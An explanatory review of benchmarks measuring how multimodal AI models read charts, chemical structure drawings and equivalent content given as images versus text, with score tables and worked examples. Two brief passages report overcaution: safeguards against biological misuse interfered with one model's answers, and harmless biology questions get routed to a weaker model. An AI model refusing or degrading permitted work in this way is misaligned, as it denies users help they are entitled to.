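Suppose page 88 of the thesis shows how fast the phenols from Scheme 4 react. Panel A plots the percentage of each compound that remains against time, with one coloured curve per compound. Panel B shows the same experiment at a higher temperature. The user asks how much less of compound 14 was left after 20 minutes in panel B than in panel A. To answer, the model must read the axis labels, find compound 14 in the legend, and match its colour to a curve. It must then follow that curve to 20 minutes, past the points where it crosses others, and estimate its height there. Finally, it must do the same for the other panel and subtract. Other questions also require counting things such as the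 data points on a curve.

### Where a reading goes wrong

Surge AI, which makes tests and data for AI developers, documented many such errors in mid-2026. It used Chartography, a set of 100 questions about charts that doctors, engineers and other professionals use at work.

Reading printed labels is the easiest operation, and Surge AI considers it largely solved, but models sometimes used a neighbouring axis label in an otherwise correct calculation. Matching a mark to what it represents is harder. On contour maps, where each band stands for a range of values, models assigned a location to the band next to the correct one. Confusing two similar colours in a legend would have the same effect.

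Models also lose track of thin or overlapping lines. One question used a Sankey diagram, which shows the size of each flow by the width of a band. Every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it.

Even when models followed the right curve, they often misjudged its height, in one case by two gridlines. If the gridlines on page 88 are ten percentage points apart, a similar mistake would turn 64% into 44%.

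In the MM-NIAH test, models asked to count the cartoons in each image of a document often returned a list with the wrong number of entries. Combining several readings adds further errors. In Surge AI's test, several models rounded each reading before calculating, although the question required precision. For example, if compound 14 is at 64% in panel A and 46% in panel B, rounding both to the nearest ten gives a difference of 10 points instead of 18.

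Reading some charts also requires knowing conventions that are not printed on them. One engineering question was about the size of a stone apron below a drainage pipe, at a flow lower than the chart covered. Engineers use the curve's lowest plotted value in that case, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart.

*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tests models on 450 engineering plots of 15 kinds, all drawn from known parameters, so the exact answers are available. Models must give intermediate readings as well as the final answer, so that readers can see which operation failed. The best models tested, which are now old, got about 80% right overall but no more than 23% on plots showing which band of frequencies a filter lets through.

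Visual clutter seems to affect models more than people. In a case study using artificial charts and questions that could only be answered visually, *ChartMuseum* (2025) found that models became much less accurate as the charts grew more complex, while people's accuracy stayed steady.

### SynthDocBench: charts inside long reports

In a real report, the exact values behind a plotted curve are often unavailable, so testers have to estimate the right answer. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the whole document. Language models write a report on a given topic and produce every chart both as a visible drawing and as a hidden record of its axes and data points. The reference answers come from the hidden records, while the models under test receive only images of the pages.

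A program recalculated the numerical answers from the records and flagged those that were off by more than 5%. This removed fewer than 2% of the chart questions. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 100 questions and accepted 96. The automatic checks compare answers with the records, not the drawing, so only the reviewers could catch a bar hidden behind a label.

The 200 reports average 51 pages and 17 charts. The 1,788 questions fall into three groups of nearly equal size. Chart questions need one chart or table, "complex" questions combine two to four pieces of evidence, and cross-modal questions need both a chart and a passage of text. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 10, and answers graded 6 or higher counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

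| Model | All | Chart | Complex | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 65.5 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

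The chart scores reflect both finding and reading, because each model first had to locate the chart in the report. For some models, accuracy depended heavily on what they had to read from the chart. GPT-4o correctly described a trend or pattern 72.4% of the time but read exact values correctly only 27.1% of the time. Gemini did about equally well on both. Verma and colleagues caution that their charts, which they drew with a common web library, may resemble charts in Gemini's training data.

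The ranking also depends on how the pages were combined into images. To stay within every provider's limits, the team joined the pages into vertical strips of five. When they gave Gemini one page per image instead, its chart accuracy fell from 75.9% to 45.1%. With ten pages per strip it rose to 83.8%, even though this limited each page to a height of 790 pixels. The researchers conclude that the model needs to see several pages together. But less sharp pages should not make charts easier to read, so another possibility is that some pages never reached the model when each was sent as a separate image.

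Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably at a disadvantage too. Under Anthropic's published rules, a strip 7,900 pixels high shrinks to 1,568 pixels, or about 314 per page, which makes ten-point type less than four pixels tall. Claude did no better with single pages, so low resolution can't fully explain its score, but the score is still weak evidence of how well it reads a chart at normal size.

### What the text-only test adds

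Verma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the extracted text without any images to find out how many questions need the pictures. It answered 29.7% of the chart questions correctly, 46 points below Gemini's score with images. They attribute the gap to visual perception, but it also reflects the difference between the two models. Giving GPT-4o the page images raised its score on the chart questions by only 16 points, to 45.7%.

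Even that comparison is rough. The team cut the text off at 60,000 characters, about half of a typical report, which may have removed some of the labels GPT-4o needed. The results also exclude 263 questions for which the software could not process the output.

On complex questions, GPT-4o scored 79.8% from the text and 36.0% from the page images, which means that most of the evidence for these questions was in words. A question can therefore require several steps without being visually difficult.

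Cross-modal questions were the hardest for every model except the smallest. The report might state that wind power overtook coal in a certain year, for example, while a chart in a later section shows the amounts, and the question asks by how much. The model has to find the statement, find the chart, read the values and combine them. The benchmark places the text and the chart in separate, non-adjacent sections, so finding one does not bring up the other. If a model completed each of the four steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would answer only

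$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the questions correctly. Chart questions leave out the search for a matching passage and the final combination. Compound 14 would pose a cross-modal question if the legend on page 88 listed only letters and the text on page 60 explained which letter stood for which compound.

### Current scores on scientific figures

Two widely used tests supply the figure directly, so they measure reading but not search. CharXiv contains 2,323 charts from research preprints in eight scientific fields, and its reasoning questions require several steps. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from FutureHouse, includes questions about complex figures from biology papers.

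In June 2026, Anthropic published results for both in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its own account of how it tested the models. The scores are for Mythos 5, the sister model, because safeguards against biological misuse interfered with Fable 5's answers. The card also covers ChartMuseum and ChartQAPro, which has varied charts from 157 real-world sources. The Chartography result comes from Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. All numbers are percentages.

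| Test, Claude Mythos 5 | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| LAB-Bench, figure questions | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| ChartMuseum | 85.9 | 93.2 |
| ChartQAPro | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Chartography | 36.0 | 85.2 |

The best models score around 90% on CharXiv, so it no longer separates them well. Surge AI says many of the remaining errors on the older chart tests seem to be mistakes in the answer keys. Its own test asks for values that are not printed on the chart, so a model can't answer by reading labels alone. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer. For example, the answer for the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile has to be between 100 and 101 cm.

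Chartography scores have risen quickly since Surge AI introduced the test, when the best model reached 45%. The table below combines Anthropic's results for several generations of models. The results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's September system card, and the last four come from its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives no scores with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
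|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4 | – |

The three highest scores are too close to rank, because with only 100 questions the standard error of a score near 72% is about 4.5 points. Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard gives scores within about two points of Anthropic's for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and lists another version of Gemini 4, called Argon, first with 71.6%. Neither source includes GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

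These results cover newer models than SynthDocBench, whose newest date from early 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 29.6% and 26.1% on Surge AI's leaderboard. The best current models get well over twice as many of these difficult readings right, but without tools they still get more than a quarter wrong.

Claude users who select Fable 5.2 may not always get it, because its safeguards send many biology questions to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic has reduced the number of harmless questions that trigger these safeguards, but a question about a figure in a biology thesis could still go to the weaker model.

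### How a model crops and measures

In Anthropic's tests with tools, the model gets an image-cropping tool and a container (an isolated computing environment) that holds the image file and standard programming libraries.

For the graph on page 88, the model would first look at the whole image and pick a rectangle around the legend. The tool crops that part of the file and returns it as a new image with its own allowance of visual tokens. The model can then do the same with the curve near 20 minutes, and crop again if it misses the right spot.

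With code, the model can also measure instead of estimating by eye. Suppose that two labels on the vertical axis have the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and lie at pixel rows $p_1$ and $p_2$. A point on the curve at row $p$ then has the value

$$v = v_1 + \frac{p - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

If 0% is at pixel row 900, 100% is at row 100 and the curve is at row 388, compound 14 is at 64%. A two-pixel error changes this by only a quarter of a percentage point, but that precision doesn't help if the model measured the wrong curve. On a logarithmic axis, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.

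The gain was largest on Chartography, where Fable 5.1 went from 42.6% to 86.2%. Without tools, Opus 4.8 scored less than a quarter of what Fable 5.2 did, but once it could crop and calculate, it slightly exceeded Fable 5.2's score without tools. Much of the older models' difficulty was therefore in reading the image precisely, since they usually used accurate readings correctly.

Cropping alone may account for much of this gain. 0dev's *Zoom Tool Dramatically Boosts Vision Model Accuracy on Chartography Benchmark*, an anonymous summary of a demonstration by Anthropic, reports that a zoom tool raised Fable 5 from 29% to 73% and the smaller Sonnet 5 from 13% to 44%. Fable 5 reached 84.2% with the full set of tools in Anthropic's own report, but the two sources also give different scores without tools, so the 11-point difference can't simply be credited to code.

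A similar pattern appears on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test in which a model locates buttons and other elements that take up less than 0.1% of a screenshot on average. Tools raised the older Claude Mythos Preview's score from 79.3% to 93.0%, but Mythos 5's only from 87.3% to 90.7%. Mythos 5 had a higher image-size limit than Mythos Preview, which had the same limit as older Claude models. A model that starts with a sharper image probably gains less from enlarging it, although the two models also differ in other ways.

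Tools made little difference on ChartQAPro and the LAB-Bench figure questions. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional tasks based on real PDFs, Fable 5.1 did about as well without tools (85.4% of the grading criteria met) as with them (85.1%).

An earlier result on GDP.pdf overstated how much tools help. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 72.7% without tools and 87.6% with them. It then discovered that its test software had been cutting off some PDFs longer than 100 pages. By July, it had corrected the scores to 81.8% and 87.3%. The score with tools hardly changed, probably because the model had the complete file in its container. The correction removed about nine of the 15 points that had seemed to come from better reading, most likely because the model without tools now received the missing pages.

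Chatbots gain less from reasoning longer about a figure than from examining it more closely. Surge AI found that extra reasoning often failed to correct a wrong reading, and Anthropic found that tools improved chart scores at a lower cost than more reasoning alone. In SynthDocBench, telling models to reason step by step raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's chart accuracy from 35.3% to 40.3%, made no difference to GPT-4o's, and lowered Gemini's from 75.9% to 73.1%.

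Scores with tools apply to a chatbot only if the product gives the model those tools. Otherwise, the user has to do the cropping.

### Memory in place of sight

Most errors in SynthDocBench were plausible values that did not appear in the chart. They were especially common in crowded charts, in comparisons of several data series, and in dumbbell plots, which show two values per row as dots joined by a line. Some of these values may be bad estimates. Others may come from what the model learned in training about similar charts, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

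Researchers can test whether a model is relying on memory or sight by altering a familiar picture so that the two lead to different answers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) did this with animals, logos, game boards and other subjects. In one test, researchers added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and asked how many stripes there were, and models tended to answer three. Across all the subjects, models counted correctly about 17% of the time.

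This failure differs from describing an image that was never attached, because the models did receive the altered picture. The extra stripe was large enough to see, so a sharper image might not have helped. The models tested are several generations old, and chart reading has improved so much since then that the 17% should not be applied to current models. However, better chart scores do not establish that the problem is gone, because the expected and plotted values are close together on most charts, and a model that relies partly on expected values can still score well.

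The risk of a misreading is greatest when a figure shows something unusual. If most phenols of a certain type react quickly but the figure shows that compound 14 does not, a model might still report that it does. Asking for the curve's height at 20 minutes is safer than asking whether compound 14 reacts quickly, because the user can check a specific number against the figure.

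## Reading chemical structures

A model that misreads one line in a drawing of a molecule names a different compound, whereas one that slightly misjudges the height of a curve still gives a roughly correct answer. For example, if the model puts the chlorine atom of compound 14 one corner too far round the ring, it will answer 4-chlorophenol instead of 3-chlorophenol.

Optical chemical structure recognition, or structure recognition for short, converts a drawing of a chemical structure into machine-readable form. Specialist programs for this task are older than chatbots, and several recent studies compare them with general-purpose models on the same images.

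### What a drawing leaves out

A chemist's drawing labels only some of the atoms. Every corner, and every line end without a label, stands for a carbon atom. The drawing also omits the hydrogen atoms on those carbons. Readers work out their number from the rule that carbon forms four bonds:

$$\text{hydrogens on a carbon} = 4 - \text{bonds drawn to it}$$

A double line counts as two bonds. In 3-chlorophenol, a plain corner of the ring has one single and one double bond, which makes three, so it carries one hydrogen to make four. The corner with the chlorine already has four bonds and carries no hydrogen. The molecule has 13 atoms, but the drawing labels only three of them: the O and H of the OH group, and the Cl.

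Models often fail to apply this rule. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recognised a benzene ring and a nitro group in a drawing and then added up the two formulas from memory. They counted six hydrogen atoms, but the correct number is five because the nitro group replaces one of the ring's hydrogens.

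Drawings also contain abbreviations, such as "Me" for a carbon with three hydrogens and "Ph" for a ring of six carbons with five hydrogens. *MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the specialist program DECIMER read "Ph" as "Pb", the symbol for lead, and so replaced eleven atoms with one.

The hardest detail to read is often the arrangement of atoms in space. A carbon atom bonded to four different groups can have two arrangements, which are mirror images. In a flat drawing, only the filled or hashed wedges distinguish them. The amino acid alanine has such a carbon, so it has two forms, L-alanine and D-alanine.

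### How SMILES records a structure

SMILES represents a molecule as a line of text that follows its bonds from atom to atom. Each atom appears as its chemical symbol, usually without its hydrogens. Atoms written next to each other share a single bond unless a sign between them shows otherwise, such as "=" for a double bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a matching pair of digits marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark the atoms of an aromatic ring, such as the six-carbon ring in a phenol.

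In this notation, 3-chlorophenol is `Oc1cccc(Cl)c1` and 4-chlorophenol is `Oc1ccc(Cl)cc1`. The two strings contain the same characters and differ only in the position of one "c".

The SMILES string for L-alanine is `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`. It starts at the carbon with three hydrogens, then moves to the central carbon, which has one hydrogen and a branch containing the nitrogen. It ends at the acid group, a carbon with one double-bonded oxygen and one OH.

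The `@` records how the central carbon's neighbours are arranged in space, viewed from the atom that comes before that carbon in the string. The sign is `@` if the other three neighbours, in the order the string lists them, run anticlockwise, and `@@` if they run clockwise. Here the view is from the first carbon, and the hydrogen, the nitrogen and the acid carbon run anticlockwise.

The walk can start anywhere, so a molecule has many correct SMILES strings. `OC(=O)[C@@H](N)C` starts at the acid end and is also L-alanine. The sign changes to `@@` because the hydrogen, the nitrogen and the other carbon run clockwise when viewed from the acid carbon.

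### Which answers count as correct

Suppose a model has to transcribe a drawing of L-alanine, and the answer key contains `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`. The table shows how three methods score other answers the model might give.

| Model's answer | What it is | Same string | Canonical match | Connectivity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `OC(=O)[C@@H](N)C` | L-alanine | fail | pass | pass |
| `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` | D-alanine, the mirror image | fail | fail | pass |
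| `C[C@H](N)C(=O)N` | alaninamide, another compound | fail | fail | fail |

Comparing the strings character by character rejects a correct answer if the walk started at a different atom. For a canonical match, a program such as the free chemistry library RDKit rewrites both strings with the atoms in one standard order before comparing them. A connectivity-only match first deletes information about how the atoms are arranged in space, so it accepts the mirror image. It still rejects the last answer, which has a nitrogen in place of the final oxygen.

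Some researchers use a compromise that checks the `@` signs but ignores whether groups lie on the same or opposite sides of a double bond. The choice of rule can change a score considerably. In *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues, 2026), the same answers from one model scored 69.0% with a canonical match, 72.5% with the compromise and 81.3% on connectivity alone.

Other studies report how similar an answer is to the key, which can be misleading. If similarity is counted as the number of characters that have to change, the mirror image and alaninamide are each one character away from the key, and the correct answer in the first row is the furthest from the key.

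Chemists more often use Tanimoto similarity, which compares lists of small structural features. If $A$ is the set of features in the key and $B$ the set in the model's answer, then

$$T = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two large molecules share 60 features and each has five of its own, the score is 60/70, or 0.86, although they are different compounds. Many versions of the feature list ignore how atoms are arranged in space, so a molecule and its mirror image get a perfect 1. Partial credit is useful for tracking a model's progress during training. But as Andonian and colleagues point out, it misleads when an application needs the exact structure, such as checking whether a compound in a patent is new. The question about compound 14 also needs the exact structure.

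### Patent images and journal figures

Structure recognition works well on clean images. Andonian and colleagues tested their specialist program, OCSRGlyph, on 5,719 images of single molecules from United States patents. It scored 93.8% by canonical match. Of the 344 wrong answers they could classify, 136 had the right atoms and bonds but the wrong arrangement in space. An earlier version, trained on fewer molecules with wedge bonds, levelled off near 90%.

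OCSRGlyph has about 94 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot, and it reads images at a resolution of only 384 pixels. A cropped molecule can therefore be quite small, and a program with the right training can still read it.

Patent drawings mostly follow uniform conventions, however. Yang and colleagues collected molecules from 820 recent papers in seven leading chemistry journals, where drawings can include coloured backgrounds, arrows, numbered atoms and crossing bonds. Their test, released in May 2026, contains 5,029 cropped structures. People with a chemistry background corrected a program's first reading of each structure, and each went through at least two rounds of checks.

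The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 18 systems tested. For the last column, a system had to list every atom and bond instead of writing SMILES, and unusual bond types were simplified to ordinary ones.

| System | Type | SMILES | List of atoms and bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | specialist | 41.05 | 34.47 |
| MolNexTR | specialist | 40.90 | 34.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose | 30.06 | 15.67 |
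| InternVL3.5 | general-purpose | 25.60 | 6.88 |
| DECIMER 2.2 | specialist | 22.84 | – |
| GPT-5 | general-purpose | 19.68 | 10.00 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 7.94 | 3.74 |

MolNexTR's accuracy depended heavily on the source of the images. It scored 93.8% on the patent images under the compromise rule, but less than half that on the journal figures. The best general-purpose model scored 11 points below the best specialist program, but above some of the older ones.

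These scores probably understate how well the systems would read a typical journal figure. Yang and colleagues selected the test images from about 6,500 usable ones to cover easy and difficult combinations evenly, and they gave 93% of the final set at least one difficulty label. In their examples, all the models read the simple molecules correctly. The structure of 3-chlorophenol, with one ring, two text labels and no wedges, would be among the easiest in the test.

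The general-purpose models may also have lost some points because of notation. The prompt told them to put abbreviations in square brackets, so that "MeO" became `[MeO]`. Standard SMILES requires `CO`, so a model that wrote out the atoms could have lost credit. The prompt's only worked example is also wrong, because the SMILES given for 2-methoxypyridine-4-carbonitrile has an extra methyl group and the nitrile group in a different position. In the task with atoms and bonds, Gemini lost credit for calling the bonds of a benzene ring "aromatic" instead of alternately single and double, although both descriptions are chemically correct.

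A later comparison, *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), used different images and found less extreme results. It evaluated specialist programs and retrained vision-language models with the same scoring program. On 331 figures from chemistry journals, MolScribe scored 58.3%, the highest of the published specialist programs compared. OCSRGlyph scored well below that, although it led on patents.

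To find the cause of the gap, Guan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on software-drawn molecules. It then read 95.0% of new software-drawn molecules correctly, but only 15.4% of the journal figures. On the journal figures, 71.9% of its answers were valid SMILES, so more than half of its answers described a chemically possible but incorrect molecule. A program that only checks whether the answer is a valid structure would have missed these errors.

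Adding more software-drawn molecules to the training set did not consistently help, even on software-drawn test images. Real figures with correct labels helped far more. The score on journal figures rose to 37.2% when real figures made up about a tenth of the training data, and was 45.9% when they made up half. Those training runs also differed in other ways, but a controlled experiment with three models showed the same trend.

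*MolSight* (2026) also suggests that training is the obstacle. In its tests, general-purpose models did poorly at writing SMILES from images, and most models adapted to chemistry still did worse than specialist programs. But MolSight, a vision-language model trained to represent the connections between atoms, did better than those programs.

There is little evidence on how well programs read hand-drawn structures in a thesis. Guan and colleagues' best model scored 89.8% on UOB, a test set they describe as hand-drawn. But Yang and colleagues list the same collection as patent images, so the score is not reliable evidence that programs can read a student's drawings.

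### One drawing for many compounds

A Markush structure is a drawing that describes a family of compounds with placeholders such as R¹ and R². If R¹ has three options and R² has four, the drawing covers 12 compounds. Patents use Markush structures to claim whole families.

Chemists write such a drawing down in CXSMILES, an extension of SMILES. It puts an asterisk where the variable group belongs and stores the label in a list at the end of the string, with one entry per atom. A model can read the drawing correctly and still get this list wrong. If it leaves out one empty entry, the label R¹ moves to the neighbouring atom.

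*MarkushGrapher-2* (2026) introduced a specialist model for these drawings and a test called IP5-M, which contains hand-annotated images from the world's five largest patent offices. In July 2026, Andonian and colleagues compared that model with their own, MarkushGlyph, and two general-purpose models on the 878 publicly available images. The strict score rejects answers with extra or misplaced labels, which the original score sometimes accepts. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

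| Model | Original score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| MarkushGlyph | 58.2 | 52.1 |
| MarkushGrapher-2 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

When the team added a short description of the notation to the prompt, Claude's score rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. The images were the same, so much of Claude's failure came from not writing the answer in the expected form. The description slightly lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which already wrote standard CXSMILES. Even with the description, Claude scored less than half as much as MarkushGlyph, and notation probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

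A low SMILES or CXSMILES score therefore doesn't always mean that a model can't read the structure. A model might correctly answer "Where is the chlorine relative to the OH group?" and still write the wrong string. A score can also be too high, because neither scoring method checks the text that defines R¹ and R². A model could transcribe the skeleton correctly, misread the list of options, and still get full marks.

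On a second, smaller set of 103 images, which do include the printed definitions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.8% and MarkushGlyph scored 61.2%. Taking the most common of eight answers raised MarkushGlyph's score by 0.9 points on this set and by 2.4 points on IP5-M.

### From single molecules to whole figures

The page with compound 14 shows a dozen molecules, so the model also has to match the number to the right drawing. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical explanations, describes how this matching fails when software is built for structures arranged in a regular grid. Real figures also contain arrows and annotations, and the software leaves many structures without a number or gives them the number of a neighbouring compound.

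*BioMiner* (2026), a system that collects data on drug-like compounds from papers, reduces the risk by drawing a numbered box around every structure first. It then matches each box to a name such as "compound 12". For Markush structures, it reads the skeleton and the variable groups separately, and RDKit joins them into complete molecules. A user can mark a structure in a similar way by circling compound 14 in the image before uploading it.

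Figures that show reactions require still more matching. *RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,565 reactions in 266 figures from chemistry papers. Many of the figures show one general reaction at the top and list dozens of variants below it, and the model has to write out each variant in full. People took an average of 230 minutes to annotate a figure with a table of reaction conditions and 339 minutes to annotate one with a collection of products.

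The team measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the real reactions it found. A reaction counted only if the starting materials, products and reagents were all correct. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 23.2%, followed by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 19.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 19.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.5%, which may again partly reflect the demanding output format.

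These scores are a poor measure of how often the models read a single molecule correctly, because one misread molecule makes the whole reaction count as wrong. A model that read 60% of molecules correctly, with independent errors, would get all three molecules of a reaction right about 22% of the time. Scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the figure. Gemini scored 40.4% on figures that a reader can work through in order, but 15.2% on those where the reader has to deduce the starting material from the product.

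Sun and colleagues then gave the models the correct molecular structures to find out how much of the problem was recognition. The models still struggled, mainly with combining the parts of the figure and applying chemical knowledge, so better recognition alone would not solve the task.

Tools can help with both parts. *RxnMiner* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a structure-recognition program, a tool that fills in variable groups, and written instructions based on how experts extract reactions. On 603 reaction figures, the model's F1 score rose from 21.0% to 71.0%, or from 33.0% to 78.0% when the scoring ignored how atoms are arranged in space.

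The chemistry tools account for only part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues also ran five models in the same agent software without the tools or the expert instructions, and the models scored 9.4 to 25.5 points lower. If that range includes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at least 24.5 of its 50 points came from working in several steps as an agent. A chatbot that can run code might get some of this benefit without chemistry software, but the study did not test commercial chatbot apps.

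### Solving problems without reading every bond

Models can do well on chemistry questions with pictures and still be poor at transcribing molecules. Li and colleagues compared the two abilities in a test of symbols from five fields, including chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the elements in molecular drawings 46.1% of the time and the bonds 26.7% of the time. It scored 86.7% on predicting the product of a reaction, which sounds harder. Five volunteers with at least a master's degree scored nearly perfectly on basic chemical symbols and lower on the reasoning tasks.

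Li and colleagues conclude that the models make up for weak perception with knowledge. For instance, a model that recognises a lithium reagent may have learned that such reactions need very low temperatures, and so pick the right condition without reading the rest of the drawing. This is plausible, but the question format may also explain part of the difference. At least some of the reasoning questions were multiple choice, whereas a count of atoms or bonds is wrong if the model misses one.

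*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 models on 473 US chemistry olympiad questions, all multiple-choice and with images. GPT-5 got 93.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.0%. GPT-5 scored around 90% on the questions with molecular structures, compared with its 19.68% for writing SMILES from journal figures.

A model may need only one feature of the drawing to choose among an olympiad question's four answers, whereas writing SMILES requires reading every atom and bond. The exams are also public and go back to 1999, so some questions and answers may have been in the training data. Such exposure is less likely to explain GPT-5's 86.3% on the 2025 national exam, but that score is based on only 16 questions. Cui and colleagues estimate that human participants averaged 44.6% on the same exam.

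The strongest models used the pictures. When the researchers removed the images, the accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from about 88% to 52% on the local exams and 46% on the national ones. It still answered about half the questions correctly from the text alone, twice as many as it would have by guessing. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did slightly better on the local exams without the images.

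Chemistry training did not guarantee good results either. ChemVLM, an open model adapted to chemical images, scored about 30% on the olympiad questions and 4.79% on SMILES in MolRecBench-Wild.

The answer to a question about a thesis can also be easy to guess. If the text mentions chlorophenols, the chlorine can be in only three positions relative to the OH group, so a model that cannot read its position from the figure still has a one-in-three chance of being right. A correct answer about one of these compounds is weak evidence that the model can read the others in the figure.

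### The newest models and whole documents

A search in early December 2026 found no structure-recognition scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest general-purpose models with scores on the tests described here are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both on Markush structures. Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade answers. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the model's assessments that they checked. This is some evidence that the model understands reaction figures, but not that it can transcribe them.

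Current models probably read molecules better than these older scores suggest. Some of their rapid progress on difficult charts may carry over to chemical drawings. How much carries over is unknown, because curves and chemical bonds are drawn using different conventions.

The search also found no test that requires a model to find and read a molecular structure in a long PDF. All the structure-recognition scores above come from images that someone had already cropped, so they don't measure how well a model finds the right page.

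RxnBench is the benchmark closest to this task. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports that RxnBench includes questions about 108 complete chemistry papers, and that no model answered more than 50% of these questions correctly. Papers are usually much shorter than theses. The score also combines finding, reading and chemical reasoning, so it does not show how often a model would misread a structure after finding it.

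### Checking a structure without a chemist

The user can check a chatbot's reading by asking for the SMILES string of compound 14, pasting it into a free structure-drawing program, and comparing the drawing with the original figure. This way, the user does not have to judge a chemical name. Hu and colleagues build a similar step into their system, which redraws the molecules it has read and compares them with the original figure.

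For compound 14, the user can count the corners between the OH group and the chlorine in both drawings. The program may rotate or flip the molecule, which doesn't matter as long as the same atoms connect. Wedges need more care, because a filled wedge can become a hashed one when the program draws the molecule from the other side. If the user can't tell whether the drawings match, they can run the cropped figure through a specialist program such as MolScribe, convert its SMILES string and the chatbot's to canonical form, and check whether the two are identical.

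## Whether the same content gets the same answer as picture and as text

The drawing of compound 14 and the string `Oc1cccc(Cl)c1` describe the same molecule, so a chatbot should count the same number of hydrogen atoms in either one.

Image-text consistency can mean that a document's figures agree with its text, or that a model gives the same answer whether the same information appears as an image or as text. This second kind of consistency is harder to measure than accuracy. Many studies report only the modality gap, the difference between a model's accuracy with text and its accuracy with images.

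### Equal accuracy without agreement

Suppose a tester asks ten questions, once as text and once as images, and the model gets seven right each time.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Image | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

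The model gets seven of the ten questions right in each form, so the modality gap is zero. But it gets only four right in both forms, with three right only as text and three only as a picture. An accuracy gap, such as those between text and page images in Document Haystack and XL-DocBench, is therefore only a lower bound on how many answers change between forms.

If the two answers to a factual question disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they may still both be wrong.

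In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as images of that text, and as a mixture of the two. On systems of equations, the open model Mistral-Small got 60.7% right from text and 62.0% from each of the other forms, but it gave the same answer in all three forms only 41.3% of the time. It had transcribed all the equations correctly when asked, so an inability to read the characters does not explain the inconsistency. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most consistent, giving the same answer in all three forms for about 90% of the questions across four tests.

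### When the picture contains only words

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, looked for the causes of the modality gap in seven models. For five of their seven benchmarks, they turned typed questions into images. For the other two, they used real research-paper PDFs and Wikipedia screenshots. They compared five kinds of input: text, an image, an image with typed instructions, an image that the model had to transcribe before answering in the same reply, and an image that it had to transcribe in a separate step before answering.

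The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, with everything as text or everything as an image.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image | InternVL3.5-8B, text | InternVL3.5-8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
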